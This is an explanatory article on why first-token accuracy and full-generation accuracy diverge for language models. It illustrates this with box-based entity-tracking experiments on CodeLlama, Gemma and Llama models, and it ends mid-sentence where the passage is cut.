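# Why top-1 logit accuracy and full-generation accuracy diverge on the same language-model task, and how to read each

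## What each score measures

A language model reads text and assigns a number, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes one token at a time. Top-1 logit accuracy measures how often the model's highest-ranked token is correct at the point where the answer should begin. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write out an answer. Full-generation accuracy measures how often the answer is correct when the model writes until it stops.

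The two scores can differ widely on the same task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the open model CodeLlama-13B on what remains in a box after someone takes an object out. The model's top-ranked first token was right about 84% of the time, and its full answer was right 32% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they come from different points in the process of generating an answer.

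### From a prompt to a written answer

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which preserves their ranking. Greedy decoding then picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the result.

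Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, have a compact notation for the greedy version. Let X be the text so far and f(X) the token with the highest logit. One step of generation is then

X → X ‖ f(X)

where ‖ means "followed by". An answer of T tokens is this step applied T times. Nothing in the loop goes back and erases: a token stays in the text once the model has written it, and every later choice depends on it.

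The loop normally ends when the model picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit, as *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) describes. Evaluators often add their own stopping rules. For one set of tests, Tang and colleagues cut the text at any punctuation mark or at the first mention of another box. Read literally, that rule would cut "the peach, the watch and the apple" at the first comma. Stopping rules are part of every score on a written answer, but they have no effect on a score taken at the first token.

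### Three accuracies

All the definitions use one small example, cut down from one that Tang and colleagues use. A peach starts in Box 1, and a clock and a jar start in Box 2. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model continues from there. The target set, meaning all the items a complete correct answer must name, is {peach, watch}.

First-token accuracy is the share of examples whose highest-scoring first answer token is correct. With N examples, a prompt x for each, and F for the set of tokens that can begin an accepted answer,

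first-token accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) ∈ F]

where the sum runs over the examples and 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if it does not. In the box example F contains "peach" and "watch", and either will do. Tang and colleagues call this logit argmax accuracy (others say top-1 logit accuracy), and they had a good reason to measure it. They wanted to trace which internal components raise the logit of a correct object, and that only makes sense on examples where the model gets that one token right. Their data suit the measure too, since each of the 100 possible objects is a single token in the models they studied. Elsewhere the first token may identify much less. If the right answer is New Hampshire and the first token is "New", a model on its way to writing New York gets full credit.

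Full-generation accuracy is the share of examples whose complete written answer is correct under a stated matching rule. Writing g(x) for everything the loop produces before it stops, and G for the target set,

full-generation accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[g(x) matches G]

Evaluators differ on what counts as a match. Tang and colleagues require the exact set of objects, in any order. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had models list an actor's films and compared the titles as strings, so "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong when the list of right answers had "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Other evaluators use a second language model to compare answers, which can accept a paraphrase but can also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues require only the last token to be right after a chain of reasoning steps.

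Teacher-forced accuracy lies somewhere between the two. The name comes from a way of training models, in which the program shows the model the correct text up to each point and has it predict the next token. As a test, the evaluator fixes one reference answer y₁ … y_L and computes

teacher-forced accuracy = (1/N) Σ (1/L) Σₜ 1[f(x ‖ y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = yₜ]

where the inner sum runs over the L tokens of the reference. One pass of the model over question and reference together yields all the predictions at once, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. No prediction depends on an earlier prediction. Each depends on the correct tokens before it.

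Suppose the reference is "peach and watch" followed by the end token, four tokens in all, and the model's top first token is "jar". The evaluator marks a miss but supplies "peach" anyway, and the model then predicts the other three tokens correctly. It scores 0.75, although without that help its answer would have begun with the wrong object. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for rewriting single facts inside a model scored about 96% under the older tests it examined, but 38.5% once the model had to write its answers unaided. This kind of help was part of the reason for the difference.

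If every teacher-forced prediction on an example is right, including the end token, then greedy decoding produces exactly the reference. The first token matches, so at the second step the model has the same input that the evaluator would have supplied, and so on to the end. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* notes that an evaluator can work out from the probabilities alone whether greedy decoding would have produced a given response. With one reference answer and greedy decoding, teacher forcing can therefore overstate a model's performance in only two ways. Averaging over tokens gives partial credit for an answer the model would not have generated, and leaving out the end token ignores any text the model would have added afterwards.

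### How steps multiply

The probability that a model gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, start from this formula, which is the chain rule of probability:

p(y₁ … y_L | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁ … y_L₋₁)

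The chain rule is exact and doesn't require the tokens to be independent. If the last token in the product is the end token, the product is the probability that the model writes that answer and then stops.

The most probable first token may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose "peach" has probability 0.6 and its most likely completion has probability 0.5 given that token, while "watch" has probability 0.4 and its most likely completion has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "peach" and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although an answer starting with "watch" has probability 0.36.

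The same multiplication shows how errors compound. If each of ten independent steps succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If 0.95 is the probability the model assigns to the right token at each step, sampling produces the whole correct answer about 60% of the time, but greedy decoding produces it every time, because a token with probability 0.95 always ranks first. The 60% figure applies to greedy decoding only if 0.95 is the accuracy of each step, meaning the share of examples on which that step is correct.

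The formula can also be solved for the length at which success falls to some level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* as ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, assuming a constant step accuracy p and a model that never corrects itself. Success falls to 50% by 14 steps when p = 0.95, and by 69 steps when p = 0.99. Two models with nearly the same single-token accuracy can therefore differ greatly in their accuracy on long answers.

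Real errors are not independent, though, so the step accuracies alone do not determine full-generation accuracy. With ten steps again, each correct on 95% of examples when the earlier tokens are right, the model gets 95% of whole answers right if all the failures fall on the same 5% of examples, and 50% if no two failures fall on the same example. Independent errors would give 60%, but nothing about language models makes that figure especially likely.

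Sinha and colleagues found one source of dependence between steps by experiment. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with integers and, at each turn, a word to look up and add to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its tasks without a mistake. If turns were independent, a completion rate of half would correspond to a per-turn accuracy of about 0.955, but accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. The researchers then inserted errors into the record of the model's earlier answers at a chosen rate. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Accuracy stayed below its first-turn level even when the record had no errors, so length also lowers accuracy by itself. Models that reason before they answer did not show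 the effect of earlier mistakes.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and list reversal. They report a poor fit for the formula that assumes independent errors, (1 − r) raised to the length of the output. In their account, small errors in the attention mechanism (the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens) build up over the context until they cross a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays close to 1 for short tasks, then falls as a power of the length for longer ones, which is more gradual than an exponential decline. This account fits most of their tasks well but fails completely on one.

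A different objection is that tokens do not all carry the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, with error rate e_key, and a remainder with a much lower rate e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 100 tokens at a 1% error rate each, the uniform formula gives a 37% chance of a correct answer. If only nine of those tokens carry the 1% risk and the rest are practically safe, the chance rises to 91%. The proposal draws on other people's results and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. It is still useful for analyzing lists, where one can identify the tokens that matter.

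### The decisions in a list

In the earlier example, "Box 1 contains the", the model can correctly name either the peach or the watch first. If it names the peach, the correct choice is to continue, with a comma or "and", rather than stop. The next object must then be the watch, since the peach has already been named. After the watch, the correct choice is to stop.

A list of n items takes 2n decisions: one opening choice, n choices of whether to continue, and n − 1 choices of what comes next. First-token accuracy tests only the opening choice, which is one decision in four for a list of two items and one in twenty for a list of ten.

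The first item is probably also the easiest to name. Yan and Jia studied the internal computations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct as they listed three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At every step, the middle and later layers raised the logits of all the correct answers, including those already listed, and layers near the end then lowered those of the used answers. Naming the first item requires only the raising, but later items also require the lowering, which a first-token test doesn't measure. The evidence is limited to facts recalled from training, not read from a prompt, and to lists where all three answers were right. Because every list had exactly three items, the study also doesn't show what makes a model stop.

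*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, sets 900 research questions for AI agents that search the web. Many of the questions call for a complete list, and the hard part is deciding when to stop searching, because the task includes no signal that the list is complete. The agent has to distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "it does not exist". This decision is on a much larger scale than choosing between a comma and a full stop, but it fails in the same two directions. Under-retrieval leaves out items that belong in the answer, and over-retrieval adds items that do not.

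Recall and precision separate the two. If S is the set of items that the answer names and G is the target set,

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|  recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Precision (P) is the share of the named items that are in the target set, and recall (R) is the share of the target set that the answer names. Gupta and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), for each question and average it over questions. They also count an answer as fully correct only if the named items match the target set exactly (S = G).

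For the target set {peach, watch}, some possible answers score as follows.

| Written answer | First token | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peach | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | no |
| peach, watch, jar, clock | right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | no |
| watch, peach | right | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| jar, peach, watch | wrong | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | no |

The answer "peach" stops too early, and "peach, watch, jar, clock" runs on into the contents of Box 2. Both pass the first-token test and fail exact match. They also have the same F1, so only precision and recall side by side show that the errors are opposite. This matters in practice because one model can make both errors. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B tends to leave objects out after someone adds one to a box and to list too many after someone takes one away. The first-token test fails the answer in the last row,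 even though that answer contains everything it should and has the highest F1 of the three wrong ones.

On real questions, the gap between partial credit and exact match can be wide even for strong systems. In results Gupta and colleagues published in January 2026, the leading agent, Gemini Deep Research, had an average F1 of 81.9% but answered 66.1% of questions fully correctly. On another 10.3%, it gave the whole answer but added something extra. It found nothing correct on about 10%, and only part of the answer on the remaining 14% or so.

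### When one score limits the other

In the table, the only answer that matches the target set also has a correct first token. A fully correct answer always has a correct first token when the answer must start at the first generated token, both scores use the same examples, prompt and accepted answers, and the model decodes greedily. Under these conditions, every example that passes the full test also passes the first-token test, so full-generation accuracy cannot exceed first-token accuracy.

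When the scores nest in this way, their ratio is the share of answers with a correct first token that are correct in full. A model that scores 0.90 on the first token and 0.30 on the full answer gets the full answer right in a third of the cases where it gets the first token right. Otherwise, the ratio means very little, and either score can be higher.

The rule usually breaks when the model opens with other words. When asked what is in Box 1, a chat model may reply "Box 1 contains a peach and a watch". The top first token is "Box", which is not an object in the target set, but a program that picks the objects out of the sentence still marks the reply correct. Aliases can also break the rule, because a judge that accepts "timepiece" for "watch" will pass an answer that a fixed list of first tokens fails. A strict string comparison can instead fail an answer whose first token is right, as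 with the "Mission: Impossible" title, which is missing its subtitle. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the first token may have nothing to do with the answer.

When answers are sampled, full-generation accuracy can exceed first-token accuracy. If the correct first token is always "peach" and the model gives it a probability of 0.45 but gives "jar" 0.55, first-token accuracy is zero because "jar" always ranks first. About 45% of sampled answers will still begin correctly, and some of those may be entirely correct.

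The two scores can also differ because they cover different examples. The prompt "Box 1 contains the" has no natural continuation if the box is empty. When Tang and colleagues dropped empty boxes from one test, CodeLlama-13B's full-generation accuracy on boxes with a single change rose from 5.1% to 12.6%. If first-token accuracy were measured only on non-empty boxes and full-generation accuracy on all boxes, the gap would come partly from the choice of boxes.

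Teacher-forced accuracy has no fixed place in this order. It is low when only the first token is correct and high when only the first token is wrong. It can also fall below full-generation accuracy when the matching rule ignores order. Suppose the model writes "watch and peach", which is fully correct under the set rule, and the reference for teacher forcing is "peach and watch". The model misses the first token but may well predict the other three once "peach" is supplied, which would give it 0.75, the same score as the answer that began with the jar.

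## Objects added to a box: a correct start and half the answer

The box example comes from the boxes task, which Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Entity tracking means following how things change over the course of a text. A program generates a description of seven boxes and their contents, drawn from 100 everyday objects, and then adds up to twelve operations. Each operation puts objects into a box, removes them, or moves them from one box to another. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Kim and Schuster asked about all seven boxes at the start and after every operation, for 91 questions per scenario. They scored answers by the exact-set rule and accepted each object with or without "the".

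Kim and Schuster made their task artificial to avoid a problem they found in earlier work. In 2021, Li and colleagues reported that a simple classifier could read the contents of beakers from a model's internal activations about 75% of the time. Kim and Schuster re-examined those results and found that 87.6% of the questions were easy because the beaker either had not changed or was empty. On the other 12.4%, the classifier was right 3.1% of the time. For their own task, they left out any operation that empties a box regardless of its contents, and they reported accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question.

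### The put test

Tang and colleagues changed the wording. The original descriptions read "Box 1 contains the peach", so a model could answer some questions by finding the earlier "Box 1 contains the" and copying the next word. In the new version the object comes before the box. To study additions alone, they used prompts with a single put operation, like this one:

> The lamp is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the jar and the clock are in Box 2, the rope is in Box 3, the flute is in Box 4, the map is in Box 5, the coin is in Box 6. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the

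The correct answer is the peach and the watch, in either order. Every box in this dataset starts with at least one object and can hold up to four. An object should come right after the last "the", and each object is a single token, so the model's first token should be a whole object.

Tang and colleagues worked mostly on CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. That training helps with this kind of task. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) found in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* that after one operation on a box, Code Llama 13B named the contents correctly 61% of the time and plain Llama 2 13B 25% of the time. Tang and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The put results were as follows.

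| Model | First-token accuracy | Full-generation accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Elsewhere in their appendix, Tang and colleagues report a first-token accuracy of about 0.71 for Gemma on the same dataset. They don't explain the difference, which could come from using a different sample of prompts.

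CodeLlama often names all the objects from the opening description or all the objects from the put sentence, but rarely both. In the example above, it would write only "peach" or only "watch". Either answer is incomplete but passes the first-token test.

Under greedy decoding, the nesting rule from the previous section applies, so dividing CodeLlama's full-generation accuracy by its first-token accuracy gives the share of correct starts that become complete answers. That share is 0.19/0.91, or about 21%. Of every 100 prompts, CodeLlama starts 9 with a wrong object, starts 72 correctly but doesn't give the right set, and answers 19 correctly in full. For Gemma, the share is below 2% with either of its two first-token figures.

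Recall and precision show that these failures are mostly under-retrieval. The 19 complete answers score 1 on both measures, so if both are averages over prompts, the other 81 have an average recall of (0.66 − 0.19)/0.81, or 0.58, and an average precision of (0.91 − 0.19)/0.81, or 0.89. In a typical failed answer, nearly everything CodeLlama names belongs in the box, but it leaves out about four in ten of the objects it should have named.

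### What a correct start is worth here

A model could get a perfect first-token score on this test without using the put sentence. Every box starts with something in it, and a put never takes anything out, so repeating the opening description always gives a correct first object but never a complete answer. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3 and two versions of Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents of a box whatever happened to it afterwards. A model that used only the put sentence would also get a first-token score of 100%. CodeLlama's first-token score of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that it tracks changes, and its full-generation score of 0.19 is much more informative.

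First-token accuracy is precision estimated from one item per answer, and it contains no information about recall. If an evaluator cut every answer off after its first object, each shortened answer would have a precision of 1 or 0, and the average over all prompts would be the first-token accuracy.

On the put test, the estimate is close. CodeLlama's precision and first-token accuracy are both 0.91, and Gemma's are 0.63 and 0.62. The figures would match if the model listed objects from only one group in each answer, because each answer would then be entirely right or entirely wrong. The match could also be a coincidence, and Gemma's figures would no longer match if its true first-token accuracy is 0.71.

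Gemma often makes the same either/or error as CodeLlama, but its precision is lower, at 0.63, for at least two unrelated reasons. In about 15% of all cases it writes "key", apparently because "contains the key" is a common phrase in its training text. This answer typically has zero precision and recall. In another 15% it lists every object in the prompt, which gives perfect recall but a precision of perhaps 0.2, since the seven boxes hold about fifteen objects in total and only about three belong in the queried box. On these rough numbers, the two errors account for about 27 of the 37 points of precision that Gemma loses. Readers can't tell from the overall precision whether Gemma is repeating a common phrase or failing to pick out the right box, and these problems would need quite different fixes.

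### Tracing a circuit from one token

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to find which parts of the model produce the answer. They took their method from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which used a simpler version of the task with seven boxes, a single object to name and no operations. In that version the first token is the whole answer, so a score on that token leaves out only whether the model stops there.

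The method, path patching, works on attention heads, the units of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers run the model on a prompt, run it again on a prompt with different objects and boxes, and then repeat the original run with part of one head's output replaced by its value from the other run. Prakash and colleagues score each replacement by its effect on the probability of the correct object:

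score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75 and the head evidently matters. The heads with the most negative scores form a candidate circuit. In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 heads was as accurate as the whole model, at 66%. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

To apply this to additions, Tang and colleagues took prompts where the queried box held one object from the description and one from the put sentence, and traced a circuit for each object. Tracing requires a correct first token, so they kept only prompts where the highest-ranked token was a target object. They ranked the heads by their average effect over 200 of these prompts.

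That is a sensible filter for the purpose, but it selects for correct starts, not correct answers. If the 21% rate holds for these two-object prompts, CodeLlama would have completed the answer on only about 42 of the 200. Gemma would have done so on about three.

Having two correct objects also complicates checking a circuit. A model that writes "watch and peach" is right, but a test for "peach" as the top token would fail it. Tang and colleagues therefore used top-k accuracy, which is how often each target object appears among the k highest-ranked tokens, with k set to the number of targets. If the ranking at the first position is watch, peach, jar, both objects count as found, but if it is watch, jar, peach, only the watch does.

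Top-k accuracy is more demanding than first-token accuracy, because both objects have to rank near the top. But it still uses the logits at only one position. A model can rank the watch first and the peach second, then write "watch" and stop, which gives full top-k accuracy but a recall of 0.5.

With these tools, Tang and colleagues found that described and added objects reach the top of the ranking in much the same way. Some heads, active at the earlier mention of the box, pick up which object goes with it. Others pass along the object's position in the text, and a last group looks up the object at that position and raises its logit. The circuits for described and added objects share a fair number of heads in the later stages but few in the earlier ones, and both pass the position along in the same internal format.

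This accounts well for how CodeLlama can begin with either the peach or the watch. The circuits don't cover the next step, where the model produces either "and" or a full stop and where most of its answers go wrong. The closest thing to a clue comes from Gemma, where one group of heads seems to favor either the described object or the added one, depending on which circuit the heads come from, and some heads outside the description circuit appear to suppress the described object. This might partly explain why the model names only one object, but the experiments don't test it.

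A separate experiment has more to do with the length of the answer. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect, from the model's activations, whether a given object was in a given box. They then erased the signal the classifier relied on at the added object ("watch" in the example) and let CodeLlama write its answer. The model often dropped both the watch and the peach, though a clean result would have dropped only the watch. In their place it named other objects, usually ones next to the right ones in the text. Most of the time it still named the same number of objects as before.

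They take this as a sign that the model tracks how many objects to name separately from which ones. If so, some half-answers could be counting errors, where the model has both objects available but stops too soon. The evidence is thin because it is a side result on one model, starts from prompts the model had answered correctly, and gives no figure for "most of the time". A more direct test would be to supply "peach" and compare the logits of "and" and the full stop.

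### Inability or format

"Box 1 contains the peach" is true even when the watch is also in the box. The bare prompt includes no request for a complete list, so a model might stop early because it has not understood the task rather than because it has lost track of the watch.

Tang and colleagues tried other prompts on a second dataset, which mixes all three operations and includes empty boxes. One prompt added an instruction, which included telling the model to write "nothing" for an empty box. Another added two worked examples to the instruction, and the last asked for the contents of all seven boxes at once. They ran these prompts on CodeLlama-13B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The figures are full-generation accuracy, in percent, after one or two changes to the queried box.

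| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B, one change | CodeLlama-13B, two changes | Llama-3.1-70B, one change | Llama-3.1-70B, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare completion | 5.1 | 23.1 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| Instruction only | 31.6 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 42.0 |
| Instruction and two worked examples | 16.1 | 12.3 | 91.3 | 73.7 |
| The same, all boxes at once | 20.4 | 37.6 | 91.5 | 78.6 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt raises Llama-3.1-70B's score from 28.8% to 91.3%, with the same weights and the same questions, so the model could clearly do far more than its bare-prompt score suggested. The examples may not have taught it to finish its lists, though, because much of the rise seems to come from empty boxes.

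CodeLlama's bare-prompt score rises from 5.1% to 12.6% when empty boxes are left out, which gives an estimate of the size of that effect. If CodeLlama got none of the empty boxes right, non-empty boxes made up 5.1/12.6, or about 40%, of the questions. Llama could then get at most 40 points from non-empty boxes, so at least 51 of its 91.3 points must come from boxes where the right answer was "nothing". A model is unlikely to give that answer on a bare prompt, even one that doesn't end in "the".

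By the same arithmetic, Llama's accuracy on the non-empty boxes is at most 71% with the bare prompt and at least 79% with two worked examples. So the examples probably helped it name objects too, though the improvement could be modest.

Results on longer sequences fit this explanation. Most boxes in this dataset start with one object, so a box is often empty after an odd number of changes but rarely after an even number. Without worked examples, the instruction raised Llama's score after one, three, five and seven changes, and lowered it after two, four and six. The instruction seems to have taught the model to write "nothing", perhaps too readily, and did little to improve its lists. With two worked examples, the score was higher at every length.

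CodeLlama-13B gained much less. Its best result after one change was 31.6%, with the instruction alone, and adding worked examples halved that. Kim and colleagues got 61% from the same model after one operation. They used the original wording, gave two worked examples, asked for all the boxes at once and restricted the output to the expected format, because smaller models kept departing from it or skipping boxes. The closest prompt in the table gave 20.4%. Forcing the format is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since it raised Llama 2 70B's overall score only from about 55% to 62%. The wording and the mix of full and empty boxes also differed.

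Worked examples may matter less for models that already follow instructions well. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 did only slightly worse without them, as long as the prompt specified the answer format.

Format explains much of why scores are low on the mixed dataset, more for Llama-3.1-70B than for CodeLlama-13B. It is still unclear how much format explains the half-answers on the put test, because Tang and colleagues report those scores only for the bare prompt. Rerunning the put test on non-empty boxes with two worked examples would largely answer this. The circuits might also need retracing, since there are signs that worked examples change how CodeLlama handles removed objects.

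These models date from 2023 (Code Llama) and 2024 (Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), so their error rates are no guide to how often a current model gives half an answer. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that following objects through numbered boxes, as this task requires, is fundamentally different from the tracking that ordinary reading requires, and reports much better results on stories.

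## Objects removed from a box: a correct start and too long an answer

After someone adds an object to a box, CodeLlama-13B usually begins with a correct object and stops too soon. After someone takes an object out, it again begins correctly most of the time, but then it goes on to name things that are no longer in the box or never were. Tang and colleagues tested this on prompts with a single remove operation, like this one:

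> The lamp is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the jar and the clock are in Box 2, the rope is in Box 3, the flute is in Box 4, the map is in Box 5, the coin is in Box 6. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 2 contains the

The correct answer is the clock alone. CodeLlama's first-token accuracy was about 0.84, but its full-generation accuracy was 0.32, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.54. Its answers included most of the correct objects, but on average nearly half of the objects listed were wrong. On the put test, by contrast, recall was lower than precision.

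### Which boxes the scores cover

If both scores cover the same prompts, 38% of correct starts become complete answers (0.32 / 0.84). Tang and colleagues mention excluding empty boxes only when they report the full-generation figures, but the first-token figure very probably excludes them too, because they drop empty boxes from most of their experiments. If it did include empty boxes, each would count as a failure, and accuracy on the other boxes would be between 0.84 and 1. That would lower the share only slightly, to between 32% and 38%.

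A more important uncertainty is whether Tang and colleagues' figures cover only the box that lost an object. They don't say, and the dataset has a question about each of the seven boxes after every removal. About three quarters of boxes start with a single object under the distribution they drew from, so a box that loses something is usually empty afterwards and drops out. If the figures covered every remaining box, roughly 95% of the questions would be about boxes that the removal didn't change.

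They report that a failed answer either repeats the box's original contents, including the removed object, or gives what is left over along with objects from adjacent boxes. This fits the narrower reading, because only a box that has lost something can have left-over contents.

On that reading, CodeLlama begins its answer with a wrong object on 16 of every 100 prompts, begins correctly but gives the wrong set on 52, and answers 32 correctly in full. If recall and precision are averages over prompts, the 68 failed answers average 0.75 recall and 0.32 precision. Even if all 16 wrong starts had a precision of zero, the other 52 answers would average only 0.42, below the 0.5 that would come from repeating the original contents of a two-object box. Some of those 52 answers therefore probably include wrong objects besides the removed one.

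First-token accuracy was a good estimate of precision on the put test, where both were 0.91 for CodeLlama. On the remove test, it was 30 points higher than precision because the first object in an answer was much more likely to be right than the later ones.

The 0.84 is still evidence that the removal has some effect. A model that ignored the removal and listed the original contents in order would start with the wrong object whenever the first one had been removed. With two objects in the box, each equally likely to be removed, it would start correctly about half the time.

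### One answer, token by token

The table follows CodeLlama's typical mistake on the prompt above, using invented logits.

| Text so far | Highest logits | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| Box 2 contains the | clock 9.0, jar 7.5, rope 6.6 | clock |
| … the clock | and 8.2, full stop 7.9 | and |
| … the clock and | the 9.5, a 5.0 | the |
| … the clock and the | jar 7.4, rope 6.8, clock 4.1 | jar |
| … and the jar | full stop 8.6, and 7.0 | full stop |

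The clock ranks first by a comfortable margin, so the answer passes the first-token test. The model should stop at the next token, but it continues with "and", whose logit is 0.3 higher than the full stop's, making it about 1.35 times as probable. If the full stop's logit had been 8.3, the full answer would have been correct and the first-token score would have been the same.

Once the model has written "and the", no correct object is left to name. Yan and Jia found that models listing facts from memory lower the logits of answers they have already given. If the same happens here, the clock's logit falls and the jar's becomes the highest. Lowering the logit of the jar, the removed object, to 6.0 wouldn't help, because the model would then write "rope", which is also wrong, and the precision would still be 0.5.

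In Tang and colleagues' account, too, the left-over object usually has the highest probability, which keeps first-token accuracy reasonable. They did not measure the choice between "and" and the full stop, so the second row of the table is only a plausible explanation of the error.

### A tag on the object

CodeLlama seems to gather the contents of one box when the question arrives, rather than keep an inventory of every box and update it after each sentence. Such an inventory would make removing the jar simple. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers, known as probes, on the model's activations at the last word of the prompt. Probes for the location of every mentioned object, across all the boxes, were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%.

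Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with a different operation. They told four Gemma and Llama models to swap the contents of two boxes, then traced how information reached the answer. The object came directly from the sentence that first mentioned it. Information about the swap arrived separately and redirected the lookup from one box to the other. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Their score checks whether the correct object has the highest logit among the candidates, so, like first-token accuracy, it can't detect an answer that is too long.

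If the model never rewrites its record of Box 2, the jar stays in that record, and something must make the model less likely to name it when asked what the box contains. To find out what does this, Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without the removal sentence. In 500 cases, the object was removed from the queried box, and in another 500, from a different box. The removed object was always listed first in its box, so a model that repeated the original order would start with the wrong object.

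Adding the removal sentence raised the logits of most objects in the prompt, possibly because it made clearer that the answer should be an object from the text. When an object was removed from the queried box, its own logit hardly changed on average, but it fell in the ranking because the logits of other objects rose above it.

The removed object also fell in the ranking, though by less, when the removal was from another box. This suggests that the model marks the jar as gone from everywhere, not just from Box 2. This shortcut is harmless in the original task because each object exists only once and Kim and Schuster generated only valid operations. An object that leaves its box is therefore never the right answer for any other box unless a later operation puts it back.

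In most of the other models that Tang and colleagues checked, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the relative fall in accuracy is also largest when an object was removed from the queried box, smaller when one was removed elsewhere, and smallest for the rest. The pattern also appears in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they class as models without code pretraining, so training on code probably doesn't cause it.

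#### Erasing the tag

To locate the mark, Tang and colleagues trained 700 more probes, one for each object-box pair. Each probe classified its pair as absent, present or removed. In the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes detected the removal at both "jar" and "2", most clearly in the early layers. The signal at the box number was stronger at first but weakened as operations accumulated, while the signal at the object stayed nearly constant.

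A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether erasing the detected signal changed the model's answers. They took 100 removal prompts that CodeLlama had answered correctly, deleted the signal one layer at a time, and had the model generate its answer again. Deleting the signal at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Deleting it at the box number, "2", did not, and neither did reversing the signal there or strengthening the opposite one. The model's answers therefore depend on a signal at the object's name that marks the object as removed, even though a more specific signal, linking the object to its box, is present at the box number. Llama-3.1-70B behaved the same way.

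When someone puts an object into a box, erasing the signal at the box number takes only that object out of the answer. Additions therefore use the link to the box, unlike removals.

How the tag lowers the object's ranking is still unknown. Tang and colleagues tested whether the removal sentence passes on a position in the text, as the circuits for additions do, but the swap they tried changed the answer as predicted only about 15% of the time. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models handle "not" partly by suppressing the negated concept but mainly by constructing a representation of its opposite. A removed jar has no obvious opposite, so models may rely mostly on suppression in this case.

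#### Why weak suppression is not the whole explanation

Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama lowered the removed object's logit no more on prompts where its first token was right than on prompts where it was wrong. The object's rank fell slightly less on the prompts the model got right. If too little suppression caused the failures, both drops should have been larger on those prompts. The other models showed no consistent pattern either, and Tang and colleagues conclude that something else probably causes the failures.

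Their comparison covers only the first token, but by the count above, about three quarters of the failed answers go wrong after it. Nobody has compared prompts where the model stops after the clock with prompts where it continues. As with additions, it would be useful to measure the gap between the logits of "and" and the full stop, here with and without the removal sentence. CodeLlama may separately track how many objects to name and which ones, as the experiments on additions suggested. If so, a removal could lower the jar's ranking but leave the count at two, and the model would name another object in the jar's place.

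The wording of a removal may also make errors more likely, since "Remove the jar" mentions the jar again just before the question. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a conversation states a preference, updates it, and later mentions the old preference while saying explicitly that it is out of date. Qwen2.5-7B gave the old preference in 14.8% of answers, and in 36.7% when that mention was closer to the question. GPT-4o never gave it in either version, so a stronger model can avoid the effect, at least in short conversations.

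### Three tests where the tag removes too much

A tag that applies to every box should cause errors whenever an object with that name belongs in the answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations:

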